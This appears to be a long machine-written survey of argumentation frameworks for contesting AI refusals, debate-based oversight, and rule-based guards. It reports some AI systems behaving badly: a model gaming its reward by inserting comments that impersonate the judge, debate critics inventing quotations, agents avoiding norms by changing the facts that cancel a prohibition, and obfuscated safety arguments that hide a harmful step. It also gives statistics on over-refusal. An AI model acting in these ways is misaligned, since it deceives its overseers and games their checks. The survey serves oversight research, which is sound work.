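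Floating reinstatement shows why majority opinion cannot settle the matter. Suppose the objection to the engineer's security fix is that nobody has authorised him. One company record lists him as the service's owner, and another lists him as a contractor hired by the owner. One of the records must be wrong, but he is authorised either way, so it seems right to dismiss the objection. Now suppose he made both claims himself. Someone who gives two incompatible accounts deserves less trust, so the objection should stand. The attacks are the same in both cases, so no semantics based only on the attacks can give the right answer in both. The designer has to add an argument that the engineer's accounts conflict.

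For an AI assistant, the consequences of mistakes are a better reason for choosing a semantics than how well it matches human judgement. But the experiments show that grounded semantics will often leave open a question that users consider settled, so the assistant has to explain why it is still open.

### Can people read the graphs?

In *Reasoning on conflicting information* (Guillaume, Cramer and colleagues, 2022), the 130 Luxembourg students drew arrows to show which arguments attacked which before they judged the arguments. Working alone, they drew 64% of the intended arrows, and after group discussion they drew 80%. They correctly left out about 80% of the arrows that did not belong, both before and after discussion. Discussion clearly helped them find the intended attacks, but each group had three to five people working on graphs of only three to five arguments, and a company is unlikely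 to assign that many reviewers to every refusal.

Reading a finished graph may be easier than drawing one, but the evidence on whether graphs help is mixed. In *Graphical Representation Enhances Human Compliance with Principles for Graded Argumentation Semantics*, 96 people were randomly assigned to read arguments either as text alone or as text with a graph. Those who had the graph complied better with the principles, one of which is that an argument without attackers is more acceptable than one with attackers. However, Petrović and colleagues (2024) found that graphs improved neither understanding nor compliance with reinstatement.

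Reading effort seems to rise quickly with the number of arguments, though the evidence is indirect. Rahwan and colleagues' participants rated their understanding at 4.6 out of 7 for problems with three arguments and 4.0 for floating reinstatement, which has four. In Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues' experiments, 26% of people dropped out when they had to read all the arguments at once and 21% when they read them one by one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

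Realistic cases produce much larger graphs. ABDA-NL is a program that lets people read and edit an ASPIC− theory in plain English. Its version of *Popov v. Hayashi*, a court case about who owned a baseball, has 77 arguments and 24 attacks, whereas the largest graph in the treasure experiment had eight arguments. To keep a graph of this size readable, the program explains each conclusion as a tree of challenges and replies, and shows only the counterarguments that matter under grounded semantics. Before a user suspends an assumption, it lists the conclusions that would change. Bowers and colleagues do not report a test of whether these features help users find mistakes. The shortened tree should make a decision easier to follow, but it should not help users notice that an attack is missing.

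People may also trust a verdict too much because a program computed it from a neat diagram. Vasileiou and colleagues list over-reliance as an unsolved problem for argument-based assistants. They also cite evidence that the format of a medical explanation affects how well patients and doctors understand it and how much they trust it. The experiments on reinstatement and semantics cannot measure over-reliance, because participants judged the arguments without seeing a computed verdict.

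### Feeling fairly treated and getting errors corrected

Contestability can make people feel better about a decision without improving the decision. Leofante and colleagues cite user research by Yurrita and colleagues (2023) as evidence that contestability can affect how fair people think an AI system is. Perceived fairness matters because people are more likely to use an appeals process they consider fair. But it doesn't measure how many wrong decisions were reversed, since a company could reject every appeal and still get better ratings than a company that doesn't allow appeals.

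User reactions to refusals show how far the two can diverge. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to play users with harmless or harmful motives and rate eight responses each. The responses took five forms:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
- partial compliance, which gives general information without usable details
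- full compliance

The form of the assistant's response had a large effect on people's ratings, but the motive they were playing had almost none. People liked full compliance best, even when playing someone with a harmful motive, and flat refusals least. Giving a reason for refusing improved ratings, especially of how transparent the assistant seemed. Partial compliance helped much more, with less than half the negative effect of a flat refusal.

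Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as a way to combine safety with a good user experience. But it makes a decision hard to contest, because a partially compliant response, as they define it, never states that it is refusing anything. If the tenant asks how to open her lock and gets general remarks about how locks work, she will be less annoyed than by an open refusal, but she may not realise that the assistant withheld the instructions and that she has a refusal to dispute. The assistant could also say what it left out and why, but the study does not show how much of the improvement in user experience would remain if it did.

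The study by Zheng and colleagues also gives a reason not to treat users' approval as evidence that a refusal was correct. The form of the response strongly predicted what people considered ethically appropriate, even after the researchers accounted for the motive. Each exchange had only one turn, so nobody could respond to the assistant's reasons.

The designers of ArgEval, the brain tumour system, knew the right answer before they made their correction, so it does not show that a doctor would have found the same mistakes. Evidence about how people correct decisions in practice has to come from people who try to change them without knowing the right answer in advance.

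### A trial of graphs against prose

None of the experiments described here tests whether overseers catch more wrong refusals with an argument graph than with a prose explanation. In 2026, Vasileiou and colleagues still listed as an open question whether people and argument-based systems make fewer errors together than either does alone.

A trial could answer this by randomly assigning reviewers to see an assistant's decisions with an argument graph, with a prose explanation from an ordinary assistant, or with no explanation. All reviewers would also see the request and the company's policy. A fourth group could read the graph's contents rewritten as prose, which would show whether any benefit comes from the diagram or from the arguments in it.

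As in experiments with human judges of AI debates, the researchers need cases with known answers. A panel would agree beforehand on the right decision for each case. Each reviewer might judge 40 cases, ten each of wrong refusals, wrong permissions, correct refusals and correct permissions. Including correct decisions would reveal any reviewer who overturns everything. Some mistakes should come from a false premise or a bad priority that the graph shows, and others from an argument missing from the graph. In some cases the explanation should also be unfaithful.

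The trial would not have to be very large. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of wrong refusals with prose and 70% with graphs. The researchers would need about 356 independent judgements of wrong refusals in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. But judgements by the same reviewer are correlated. If the correlation is 0.1 and each reviewer sees ten wrong refusals, each group would need about 676 judgements, from 68 reviewers. The number would rise further if the cases varied a lot in difficulty.

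The researchers should also measure how long each review takes. If every case is a wrong refusal, a reviewer who spends six minutes per case with a graph and catches 70% of them finds seven an hour, while one who spends four minutes with prose and catches 60% finds nine. The graph would then be worth using only where accuracy on each case matters more than the number of cases reviewed.

Reviewers with graphs show undue trust if they approve more wrong decisions than the group without explanations does. Half of the decisions here are wrong, which keeps reviewers alert, so the researchers should repeat the trial with errors in perhaps one case in twenty.

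Contestation needs a separate experiment in which the participants are users. Some would receive a bonus for getting approval for a legitimate request that the assistant had wrongly refused, and others would receive the same bonus for getting a forbidden request approved. To show a benefit, graphs would have to raise the first group's success rate without raising the second's, compared with an assistant that discusses its refusals in prose. The researchers could then apply each accepted correction to similar requests that the participants never saw, and count how many decisions it improved and how many it made worse. They should also ask participants how fairly they were treated, but report those answers separately.

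## Debate between AI systems compared with formal argument games

When a user objects to a refusal, the assistant answers, and the user may object again. Researchers in formal argumentation model such exchanges as games in which the argument graph determines the outcome. AI safety researchers have proposed a looser game, in which two models argue and a person or a weaker model picks the winner.

### A game on a finished graph

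Caminada, in *A Discussion Game for Grounded Semantics*, defines a game between a proponent, who defends an argument, and an opponent, who doubts it. Neither may add anything to the graph. The game has four moves:

- The proponent claims that an argument has to be accepted.
- The opponent challenges that argument by naming one of its attackers, which he says nobody can rule out.
- The opponent concedes an argument once he has withdrawn all its attackers, or at once if it has none.
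- The opponent withdraws an attacker once he has conceded an argument that attacks it.

The game stops if the players use the same argument twice, and the proponent then loses. The proponent has the burden of proof and so must avoid repetition.

The proponent wins the game on the engineer's graph in six moves. The proponent opens with argument a, that the assistant should make the security fix. The opponent challenges it with b, that nobody has shown who owns the product, and the proponent answers with c, the administrator's credentials. Nothing attacks c, so the opponent concedes c, withdraws b and concedes a.

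The proponent cannot win with d, the test attack. The opponent challenges it with e, the argument that the same code would work against other companies. Only d attacks e, so the proponent can reply only by repeating d, and he loses.

Caminada proves that an argument is in the grounded extension exactly when the proponent has a winning strategy for it, meaning one that wins however the opponent plays. A single win is enough to prove that the argument is in the extension. A loss doesn't prove that it is outside, because the proponent may have chosen a bad reply. The proponent can avoid bad replies by numbering the arguments according to how directly they rest on unattacked ones (here c is 1, b is 2 and a is 3) and always answering with the lowest number available. The game then takes two moves for each argument it uses, whereas an older version could take exponentially many.

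### Two models before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for training models on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two models state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which model gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so training rewards each model for exposing the other's errors.

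"AI Safety via Debate" uses the example of choosing where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side does not expect another statement to change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of a huge number of possible lines of argument. If both debaters choose their best replies, that line is evidence about all the others, just as one game of Go between strong players is evidence about the opening move.

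If we draw this debate as a Dung graph in which each statement attacks the one before, the grounded extension contains Bali. Without the statement about the expedited service, it contains Alaska. In both the graph and the debate, the result depends on whether someone supplies the last reply.

Irving and colleagues also prove how much a limited judge could settle this way. Their theorem replaces the human with a program H that runs in polynomial time, and gives the debaters unlimited computing power. If one model offers a solution x to a question q and H checks it, the method settles the problems in NP:

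∃x H(q, x)

If a second model may raise any objection y, the solution has to survive all of them:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

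Counting the primes below 2¹⁰⁰ shows how this works. Nobody can check 10³⁰ numbers one by one. In a debate, Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which also fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob picks a wrong one. They repeat this on the half he picked until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. If Alice's total is false, she loses after about 100 rounds, provided that Bob always knows which count is wrong.

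The judge has to read only a small part of such a debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a protocol in which Alice writes down the result of every step of a computation and Bob points to one he disputes. The judge reads Bob's choice, the disputed result and its two inputs, which come to 23 bits for a computation of a million steps. An overseer facing a graph with 77 arguments could save time in the same way if an opponent pointed to the one that was wrong.

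### What winning guarantees

| | Grounded discussion game | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the arguments | whoever built the graph, beforehand | the two models, as they go along |
| What ends the exchange | the players have no legal move left | a turn limit, or one side gives up |
| Who decides | the rules of the game | a person or a weaker model |
| What one win guarantees | the argument is in the grounded extension | nothing, unless both sides play optimally and the judge can assess where they end up |

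A win in the formal game is final for that graph. In a debate, a model can always produce another argument, so a win means only that the judge preferred one side when the debate stopped. The order of speaking can also affect the judge's decision. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had both debaters write at the same time because earlier work had found that judges could favour the second speaker.

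Unlike a semantics, a judge can also ignore a good reply. This may be one reason why, in Han and colleagues' comparison, a computed semantics was more accurate than a model judging the same arguments. But a judge can dismiss a false objection that nobody has answered, whereas a semantics gives it full effect.

Debate also leaves users with less to contest. Irving and colleagues intended it mainly for training, and they point out that a trained model can stop after stating its answer. An assistant trained on thousands of debates could still refuse to answer the tenant's question about her lock without giving a reason.

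### Flaws that neither side can find

The prime-counting debate works only if Bob can locate the error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where he can't. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range of possible factors into intervals and claims that none of them contains an actual factor. A standard test quickly shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so Bob knows that one of her claims is false. To find out which one, he would have to factor the number, which no known method does efficiently on an ordinary computer. Her claim about the interval he picks is probably true, and if it is false, she can divide that interval again.

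This is an obfuscated argument, one that both sides may know contains a flaw that neither can find with a reasonable amount of effort. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments emerged naturally in earlier experiments.

Argument graphs have the same weakness. Suppose an AI agent asks to run a long script and argues that it is safe because each of its 64 parts is harmless. One part is harmful, but nobody can tell which, so nobody enters an attack. The agent's argument has no attackers, so it is accepted under both grounded and preferred semantics.

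The graph gives a better result if Bob can state how he knows that there is a flaw. In the prime number case, he can enter the test result as a premise that is certain. Suppose the theory has a strict rule that a number is prime if no interval contains a factor, together with the reversals of that rule. The test result and Alice's claims about all but one of the intervals then imply that the remaining interval contains a factor. Bob can build this argument against every interval in turn. If Alice's claims all have equal priority, the grounded extension includes the conclusion that the number is not prime, and her claims about the intervals remain undecided. In the script case, Bob may suspect a flaw but have no such test to support his suspicion.

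Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, argue that doubt can be enough to reject an argument. In their example, someone hears that a violin is a Stradivarius because Alex says so, but she doubts that Alex said it. Her doubt is not a counterargument, so under any complete semantics, including grounded semantics, she must accept that the violin is a Stradivarius. Under their own semantics, she can reject an argument with a doubtful premise if nothing she accepts supports that premise. A reviewer could then refuse to run the script without naming the harmful part. But a company could also refuse any request by doubting what the user says, so someone would have to decide which doubts count.

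A graded semantics could represent doubt as a low score, but DF-QuAD is unsuitable here because it treats supporters as if any one of them might be enough. If each of the 64 claims supports the decision with a strength of 0.1, their combined strength is 0.999, even though the script is safe only if all 64 are true.

### Answering with probabilities

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate, in which Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, states how probable each one is but does not have to find the flaw. Alice picks one subclaim, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and then divides that subclaim in turn. Bob's next set of probabilities shows whether he has been consistent. In the last round, a person checks a claim small enough to judge. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she named its direction correctly, and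 loses if she got it wrong.

Suppose Alice divides the script into four parts, one of them harmful, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 1/4 chance of being harmful. If Alice picks a harmless part, his estimate was off by only 1/4. If she hides the flaw in the same way at the next level, his error is at most 1/16. Her obfuscation therefore gains her very little, and Bob has expressed his doubt without naming the harmful part.

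The first half of the theorem protects an honest Alice, assuming that she can answer every subclaim correctly and that her argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. For instance, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies favour it has a ρ of 4, however many studies there are.

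The second half protects against a dishonest Alice and needs neither assumption. Bob can limit her average payoff according to how often her answers are right, using not much more computation than she does. But his computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice has to divide a claim into only a few parts at a time.

Stability is a demanding condition for safety arguments. The script is safe only if all its parts are, and an argument that needs all four of its subclaims has a ρ of 4, the worst possible value for an argument with four subclaims. Dividing the script into 64 parts takes three rounds of division into four, after which an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 1/4⁴, or 1/256. Bob's errors have to stay well below that, and the bound on his computation grows with the square of the precision required. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find a saving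 over checking the whole argument when ρ is much smaller than the number of subclaims, but here the two are equal. The protocol rejects an honest argument if every way of dividing it is too unstable, so it errs towards refusal. A 2026 revision corrected a mistake in the main theorem that came from the original definition of stability.

### Experiments with judges

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates about reading passages did not make human judges more accurate. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a further gain from training models to win such debates. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, the benefit was weaker or absent.

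More recent work has found conditions under which debate helps even then. In Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a weaker model judged whether a stronger model's solution to a programming or logic problem was correct. In the baseline, called consultancy, only the model that wrote the solution argued about it. In debate, a critic also assessed the solution. Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, the critic recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did, and the judge checked its criticism. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without checking it.

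Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky and colleagues add mathematics problems and describe the condition for debate to help as a minimum level of ability in the judge. The kind of improvement is still encouraging for safety decisions. Where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and they rejected about as many correct solutions as before.

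Training is a harder test of debate, because a model can learn to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its answers contained such comments, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. When a critic was trained alongside the model, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic.

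With no word limit, the critic won almost every debate because the judge favoured long criticisms, so Kenton and colleagues imposed limits of up to 150 words. When they weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning, the critic often invented quotations and the judge believed them. With this weaker judge, letting the first model reply helped, whereas Elasky and colleagues found that replies made no measurable difference. Replies may matter most when the judge cannot check claims for itself.

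Carro and colleagues tested 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology. About half started with a false belief about the topic. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements. Among people who read a debate and judged it alone, the share who chose the right statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

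The result is weaker than it looks because the groups were small. The percentages imply 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, so the difference between their final scores could be due to chance, and 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's judgements, weighted by their confidence, did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

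Weaker models did not benefit consistently. GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outvoted judges gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases and corrected a wrong one in 17.7%. In panels of different models, outvoted judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. A company that used copies of one model to hear appeals might therefore lose correct objections to a mistaken majority.

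### Keeping a debate as a graph

Suppose two models debated the engineer's security fix and a reviewer approved it. A colleague later discovers that the engineer was an impostor using stolen credentials. If she has only the transcript and the verdict, she may not know whether the approval depended on the credentials. She has to ask for a new judgement, which could differ for reasons unrelated to her discovery.

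With the graph, she can attack c by adding an argument f, that the credentials were stolen. The grounded extension changes from {a, c} to {f, b, e}, so the assistant should now refuse both the fix and the test attack. She can work this out without the original reviewer or the two debaters, but somebody has to check that f is true.

Turning a debate into a graph is difficult because a transcript does not mark which statements attack which. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) takes debates with labelled attacks and supports, removes the labels, and tests whether a model given only the statements in order reaches judgments that match the results of an argumentation semantics.

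*GRASP* (2026) takes the opposite approach. A model rates how strongly each argument in a debate attacks each of the others, and a fixed calculation then ranks the arguments. Graphs of four debates had densities between 0.57 and 0.65, where 1 would mean that every argument attacks every other. The baseball case in Bowers and colleagues' program has a density of 0.004. The two kinds of graph are not strictly comparable, but someone challenging the result later would struggle to find the decisive attack in the denser kind.

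The debaters could instead record their own attacks. In *Rashomon Memory* (2026), an AI agent keeps several accounts of the same events, for example from a financial and a risk perspective. When the agent receives a question, the perspectives attack one another's answers, and the grounded extension determines which answers survive. If all the answers attack one another, the system reports the disagreement and the reasons for each attack, so someone who reads the record later can see what was unresolved and why.

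A challenger must also be able to repeat the calculation. The system in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* can store its inputs so that others can recompute a score independently. Bowers and colleagues' program lets users share a saved case through a link. The recipient can copy the case and describe a new rule for it in plain English. A language model translates the rule, and the program recomputes the result only after the user approves the translation.

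The engineer's colleague would need a record of the arguments, the semantics, the priorities and the default for undecided cases. The record would also have to show whether the reviewer had followed the graph or overruled it. If he had overruled it, correcting the graph might not answer his reason for approving the fix.

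## Prototypes that decide what an AI system may do

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) propose giving AI agents a separate component that works out what is permitted before the agent acts. This separation makes it easier to record the reasons for a decision. They argue that when one trained model both pursues its task and judges what is right, nobody can tell which considerations led to an action, and the people affected have nothing specific to dispute.

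### A therapy assistant and a patient at risk

The GRACE design has three modules. The moral module applies written rules to what the agent has observed and derives the permitted types of action. The decision-making module, which can be a language model, chooses a specific action that serves its task. The guard blocks that action if it fits none of the permitted types. A moral advisor outside the system, such as an overseer or an expert committee, reviews the agent's behaviour.

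Jahn and colleagues describe an imaginary therapy assistant that starts with two rules. It should protect sensitive information and follow a patient's explicit wishes, and the wishes take priority. A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. His location is sensitive, and only the rule about protecting sensitive information applies. The assistant cannot get help to him without revealing where he is, so it does nothing, and the guard allows this.

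The advisor objects that the assistant should have reported the risk because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module then checks whether its own rules allowed the mistake or another module ignored them. In this case its rules were at fault, so it adds a rule that foreseeable harm should be reported and ranks this above the rule on sensitive information. This is global contestation because the new rule covers every later patient.

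The correction is too narrow. The moral module ranked the new rule only above the rules that applied in the criticised case, where the patient had expressed no wish. When he sends his message again and adds a request not to intervene, the duty to report conflicts with the duty to follow his wish, and neither is ranked above the other. GRACE therefore permits either action, so a suicidal patient's request has made reporting optional. The choice falls to the decision-making module, whose reasons are the hardest to inspect. In the example, this module calls for help and the guard checks that the number belongs to an emergency service, but the module could also have left him alone.

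GRACE uses the philosopher John Horty's logic of reasons, not argument graphs. A graph would treat the second message differently. Let P be the argument for protecting the location, F the argument for following the wish, and R the argument for reporting. R defeats P, and R and F defeat each other. Every argument has an attacker, so the grounded extension is empty, and a system that passes undecided cases to a person would pass this one on.

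The preferred extensions are {R} and {F, P}. If the assistant follows the patient's wish, P is reinstated, so the assistant still has to keep his location private. In the published example, however, protecting the location is removed from the permitted types, and the guard checks only that an action fits one of the remaining types. The guard would apparently allow an assistant to leave the patient alone but sell his location to an advertiser.

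Two proof-of-concept programs, one of them for language models, show that the approach can be implemented. Jahn and colleagues still plan to measure how much the rules reduce an agent's performance, how reliably the agent obeys them, and how well it takes advice from real overseers.

### When the people affected disagree

GRACE gives the advisor the final say. Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, instead combine the norms of several stakeholders. In their example, a smart home detects marijuana in a teenager's room. It can do nothing, tell the parents, or call the police as well. The family, the manufacturer and the law supply norms, which together with the home's observations produce five arguments:

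- A (parents): do not call the police, because the parents know and should deal with it.
- B (law): call the police, because it is illegal for a minor to smoke marijuana.
- C (manufacturer): do not call the police, because the company should protect its customers' privacy.
- D (teenager): medical use does not count as illegal.
- E (observation): the use is recreational.

E defeats D, and B conflicts with both A and C. The preferred extensions are {B, E} and {A, C, E}. The system chooses between them by the values they serve, using a ranking with legality at the top and health at the bottom. Under the democratic comparison, legality outranks every value on the other side, so the home calls the police. The elitist comparison uses only the lowest value on each side, which is health for both, so they tie.

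The teenager can contest the decision by producing a prescription. If that removes E, D defeats B, which reinstates A and C, and the home does not contact the police. The parents are in a weaker position. They lost because legality ranks first, so to change the outcome they would have to dispute the ranking itself, which Liao and colleagues assume somebody has already supplied.

A later version, described in *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao et al., 2023), relies less on rankings. The system first checks whether the stakeholders' arguments already settle the conflict. If they don't, it combines the stakeholders' norms, which together may support an argument that no stakeholder had alone. If that also fails, it uses context-sensitive rules to decide whose view prevails.

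*A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* compares the reasons of individuals. It follows the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if it can be justified by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In one example, a home assistant knows that a man has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell his partner. His privacy is a reason not to tell her, with a weight of 3. Her autonomy is a reason to tell her, since she could then make better-informed choices, and it has a weight of 2. Under the last-link principle, the privacy argument defeats the autonomy argument, so the grounded extension supports keeping the secret. If the man had consented to the disclosure, an undercut would remove the privacy argument, and the assistant would tell her.

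The framework does not add the weights of reasons together, so ten relatives with a weight of 2 each would not outweigh the man's 3. The weights come from the people involved, and the designers acknowledge that people could manipulate them. If the partner claimed a weight of 4, the assistant would reveal the secret. The designers recommend entering facts as axioms to keep moral questions separate from factual ones, so if the assistant wrongly recorded that the man had consented, he could not dispute this within the graph. The designers illustrated the framework with only this example and did not test it on people.

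Agents that act in the world can also change the facts that determine what they are permitted to do. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) has argumentation-based advisors supervise an agent that learns by trial and error. He combines them because designs like Jiminy often struggle in large, uncertain settings, where the consequences of an action are unclear. While building the system, he noticed that agents could learn to game their norms, which he calls norm avoidance. For instance, an agent may bring about the condition that cancels a prohibition. Suppose an agent must not release a personnel file while a complaint is open, but has access to the complaints system. It could close the complaint, and the graph would then correctly derive a permission. Designers who write exceptions into rules therefore have to control which facts the agent can change.

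### Correcting a rule in plain English

Most people who want to contest such a decision cannot write formal rules. ABDA-NL, the program by Bowers and colleagues, uses a language model to translate their rules from ordinary English into a fixed format. Code checks reject translations that are malformed or refer to unknown rules, and the model gets up to three attempts. Another model call flags possible mismatches between the user's request and the rule. The user sees the rule as a sentence and in formal notation before approving it. Recomputing every conclusion takes milliseconds for the built-in cases.

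Users can also challenge the principles behind an argument. In the baseball case, Popov testified that he had full control of the ball when he was attacked, and under one rule such testimony is normally enough to conclude that he did. Another rule undercuts this inference because his testimony was inconsistent. The program assumes that inconsistent testimony is unreliable, but a user who disagrees can suspend that assumption. With an AI assistant, the engineer could likewise suspend the principle that a claim of ownership counts for nothing without proof.

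The checks cannot guarantee that a well-formed rule means what the user intended, and two runs may translate the same request differently. Bowers and colleagues therefore leave the last check to the user. That works for someone who wants to understand a case, but a user who wants a refusal lifted might approve any rule in their favour, so a company would have to have someone else approve the rules.

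Bowers and colleagues also let AI coding agents open and edit cases, within limits set by the user's access token. A company should not give such a token to the agent whose actions the rules govern.

### Explicit policies without argument graphs

Other designs have a written policy but no attacks between arguments. In *PL-Guard* (Chatterji, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model estimates the probabilities of certain facts about a request and a draft answer, and a logic program combines them using rules. In one example, somebody asks how to blow up a balloon and the draft refuses. The model gives a probability of 0.867 that the draft is a refusal and 0.621 that the context is harmless. The program treats the two as independent and multiplies them to get a probability of 0.54 that the refusal is mistaken. Because this is above the threshold of 0.5, the system instructs the model to answer.

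Chatterji and colleagues tested the system on XSTest, a benchmark with 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. A small model, Phi-3, wrote all the answers, and a model from another company graded them.

| Method | Safe prompts refused or needlessly limited | Unsafe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 2.0% | 22.0% |
| Policy added to the prompt | 33.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 5.2% | 6.0% |
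| PL-Guard | 14.4% | 0.5% |

PL-Guard let through 1 unsafe answer where the judge let through 12, but it mishandled 36 safe prompts against the judge's 13. Both took about half a minute per prompt. The better choice depends on how bad each mistake is and how often requests are unsafe. With the benchmark's mix of prompts, PL-Guard is better if a harmful answer is more than about twice as bad as a mistaken refusal. If only 1% of requests are unsafe, a harmful answer has to be more than about 166 times as bad for PL-Guard to be better.

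The written policy made one of the failures easy to diagnose. A user asked how to obtain another person's official record, and the answer referred them to the government office responsible. The model had estimated only a 0.060 probability that the request was harmful, so the program kept the answer. The program had calculated correctly, but the policy contained no facts about other people's records or about whether the user was authorised. Chatterji and colleagues propose adding them, although they consider the answer arguably harmless. In their tests, expanding the policy from 4 facts to 16 cut the unsafe answers from 4 to 1 and the mishandled safe prompts from 41 to 36, but expanding it to 24 changed neither number.

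An argument graph would let the user reply. He could add the premise that the other person had authorised him, which would defeat the objection, and the exchange would stay on record. The logic program could handle authorisation too, but only if a programmer had anticipated the question. But a Dung graph cannot represent a probability such as 0.621.

*LEANGUARD* (2026) depends less on a model's interpretation of the conversation. It checks each proposed tool call, such as issuing a refund or changing an account, against trusted evidence and a policy written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A proof guarantees that the system admits only calls the policy allows. If the system denies a call, the model can use the feedback to correct it. None of the argument-based prototypes offers comparable assurance that an action complies with the policy, but this assurance doesn't help a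 customer who thinks the refund policy itself is unfair.

*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) leaves the policy as ordinary text, so nobody has to formalise it. It retrieves the passages that seem relevant to a model's response. One model argues that the response breaks the policy, and another defends it. After two rounds, a judge model scores the regulatory threat and the practical threat, each from 1 to 3. A total of 2 or 3 counts as safe, 4 as borderline, and 5 or 6 as unsafe.

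In one case, a model explained how to treat diabetes with cinnamon and raw eggs. A benchmark labelled the response safe, but CourtGuard labelled it unsafe and cited a policy passage against presenting false information as fact. Anyone who disagrees can look up the passage and argue about what it covers.

CourtGuard's best version averaged 87% accuracy on eight benchmarks, one percentage point more than the best trained classifier. Its main advantage is that it can apply a new policy without retraining. When Suleymanov and colleagues swapped in Wikipedia's policy on vandalism, the system judged 90 of 100 edits correctly, compared with 86 for the same underlying model without the debate.

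It is less clear how much of this comes from the debate. In the best version, a second round of argument raised average accuracy by only about one percentage point. Adding a second policy document raised accuracy on one benchmark from 84.0% to 88.7%.

CourtGuard already produces arguments on both sides, so it would be the easiest of these systems to turn into an argument graph. A semantics could then replace the judge's scores, so that a refuted objection could no longer receive a 3. Somebody would first have to extract the attacks from the models' prose, which would introduce errors.

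### A guard that learns when to ask

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, trained a small model to review each action an agent proposes and to choose between executing it, asking the user and refusing. The guard sees the task, the agent's earlier steps and, in some cases, notes about the user's preferences. It refuses if refusal is the most probable of the three options. Otherwise it compares the probability of executing, p_E, with the probability of asking, p_A, and executes if

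p_E / (p_E + p_A) ≥ τ

The operator sets the threshold τ. Suppose the guard gives 0.6 to executing, 0.3 to asking and 0.1 to refusing, so the ratio is 0.67. The thresholds that balanced the two kinds of error best were 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system. The guard would therefore ask in the password manager and execute in the ticketing system.

On 1,436 test steps, the guard chose correctly 91.0% of the time, compared with 72.7% for Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the models without special training. The test favours the guard because it had learned from labels produced in the same way. On an email service that Chen and colleagues had kept out of the training data, its lead was smaller (85.4% against 80.8%). There it asked unnecessarily more often than Claude (16.5% against 11.5%), but it less often went ahead when it should have asked (7.7% against 20.5%). Each review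 added about 1.6 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent took for a step.

Users can change future decisions without writing a rule, by stating in their notes that they have approved some routine task. In pairs of cases where such a note changed the correct answer, the guard was right 87.0% of the time with the note present, compared with 56.5% for Claude. An attacker who could edit the notes would have the same influence, so the training data included notes written to get around safety limits.

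Contesting a single decision is harder. The guard reasons in text before it decides, but it writes its explanation afterwards, so the explanation may not reflect how it reached the decision. A graph computed from fixed rules would show which missing fact left the case undecided, so the assistant could ask for that fact. But somebody would have to write those rules for each service.

### Written rules or trained judgement

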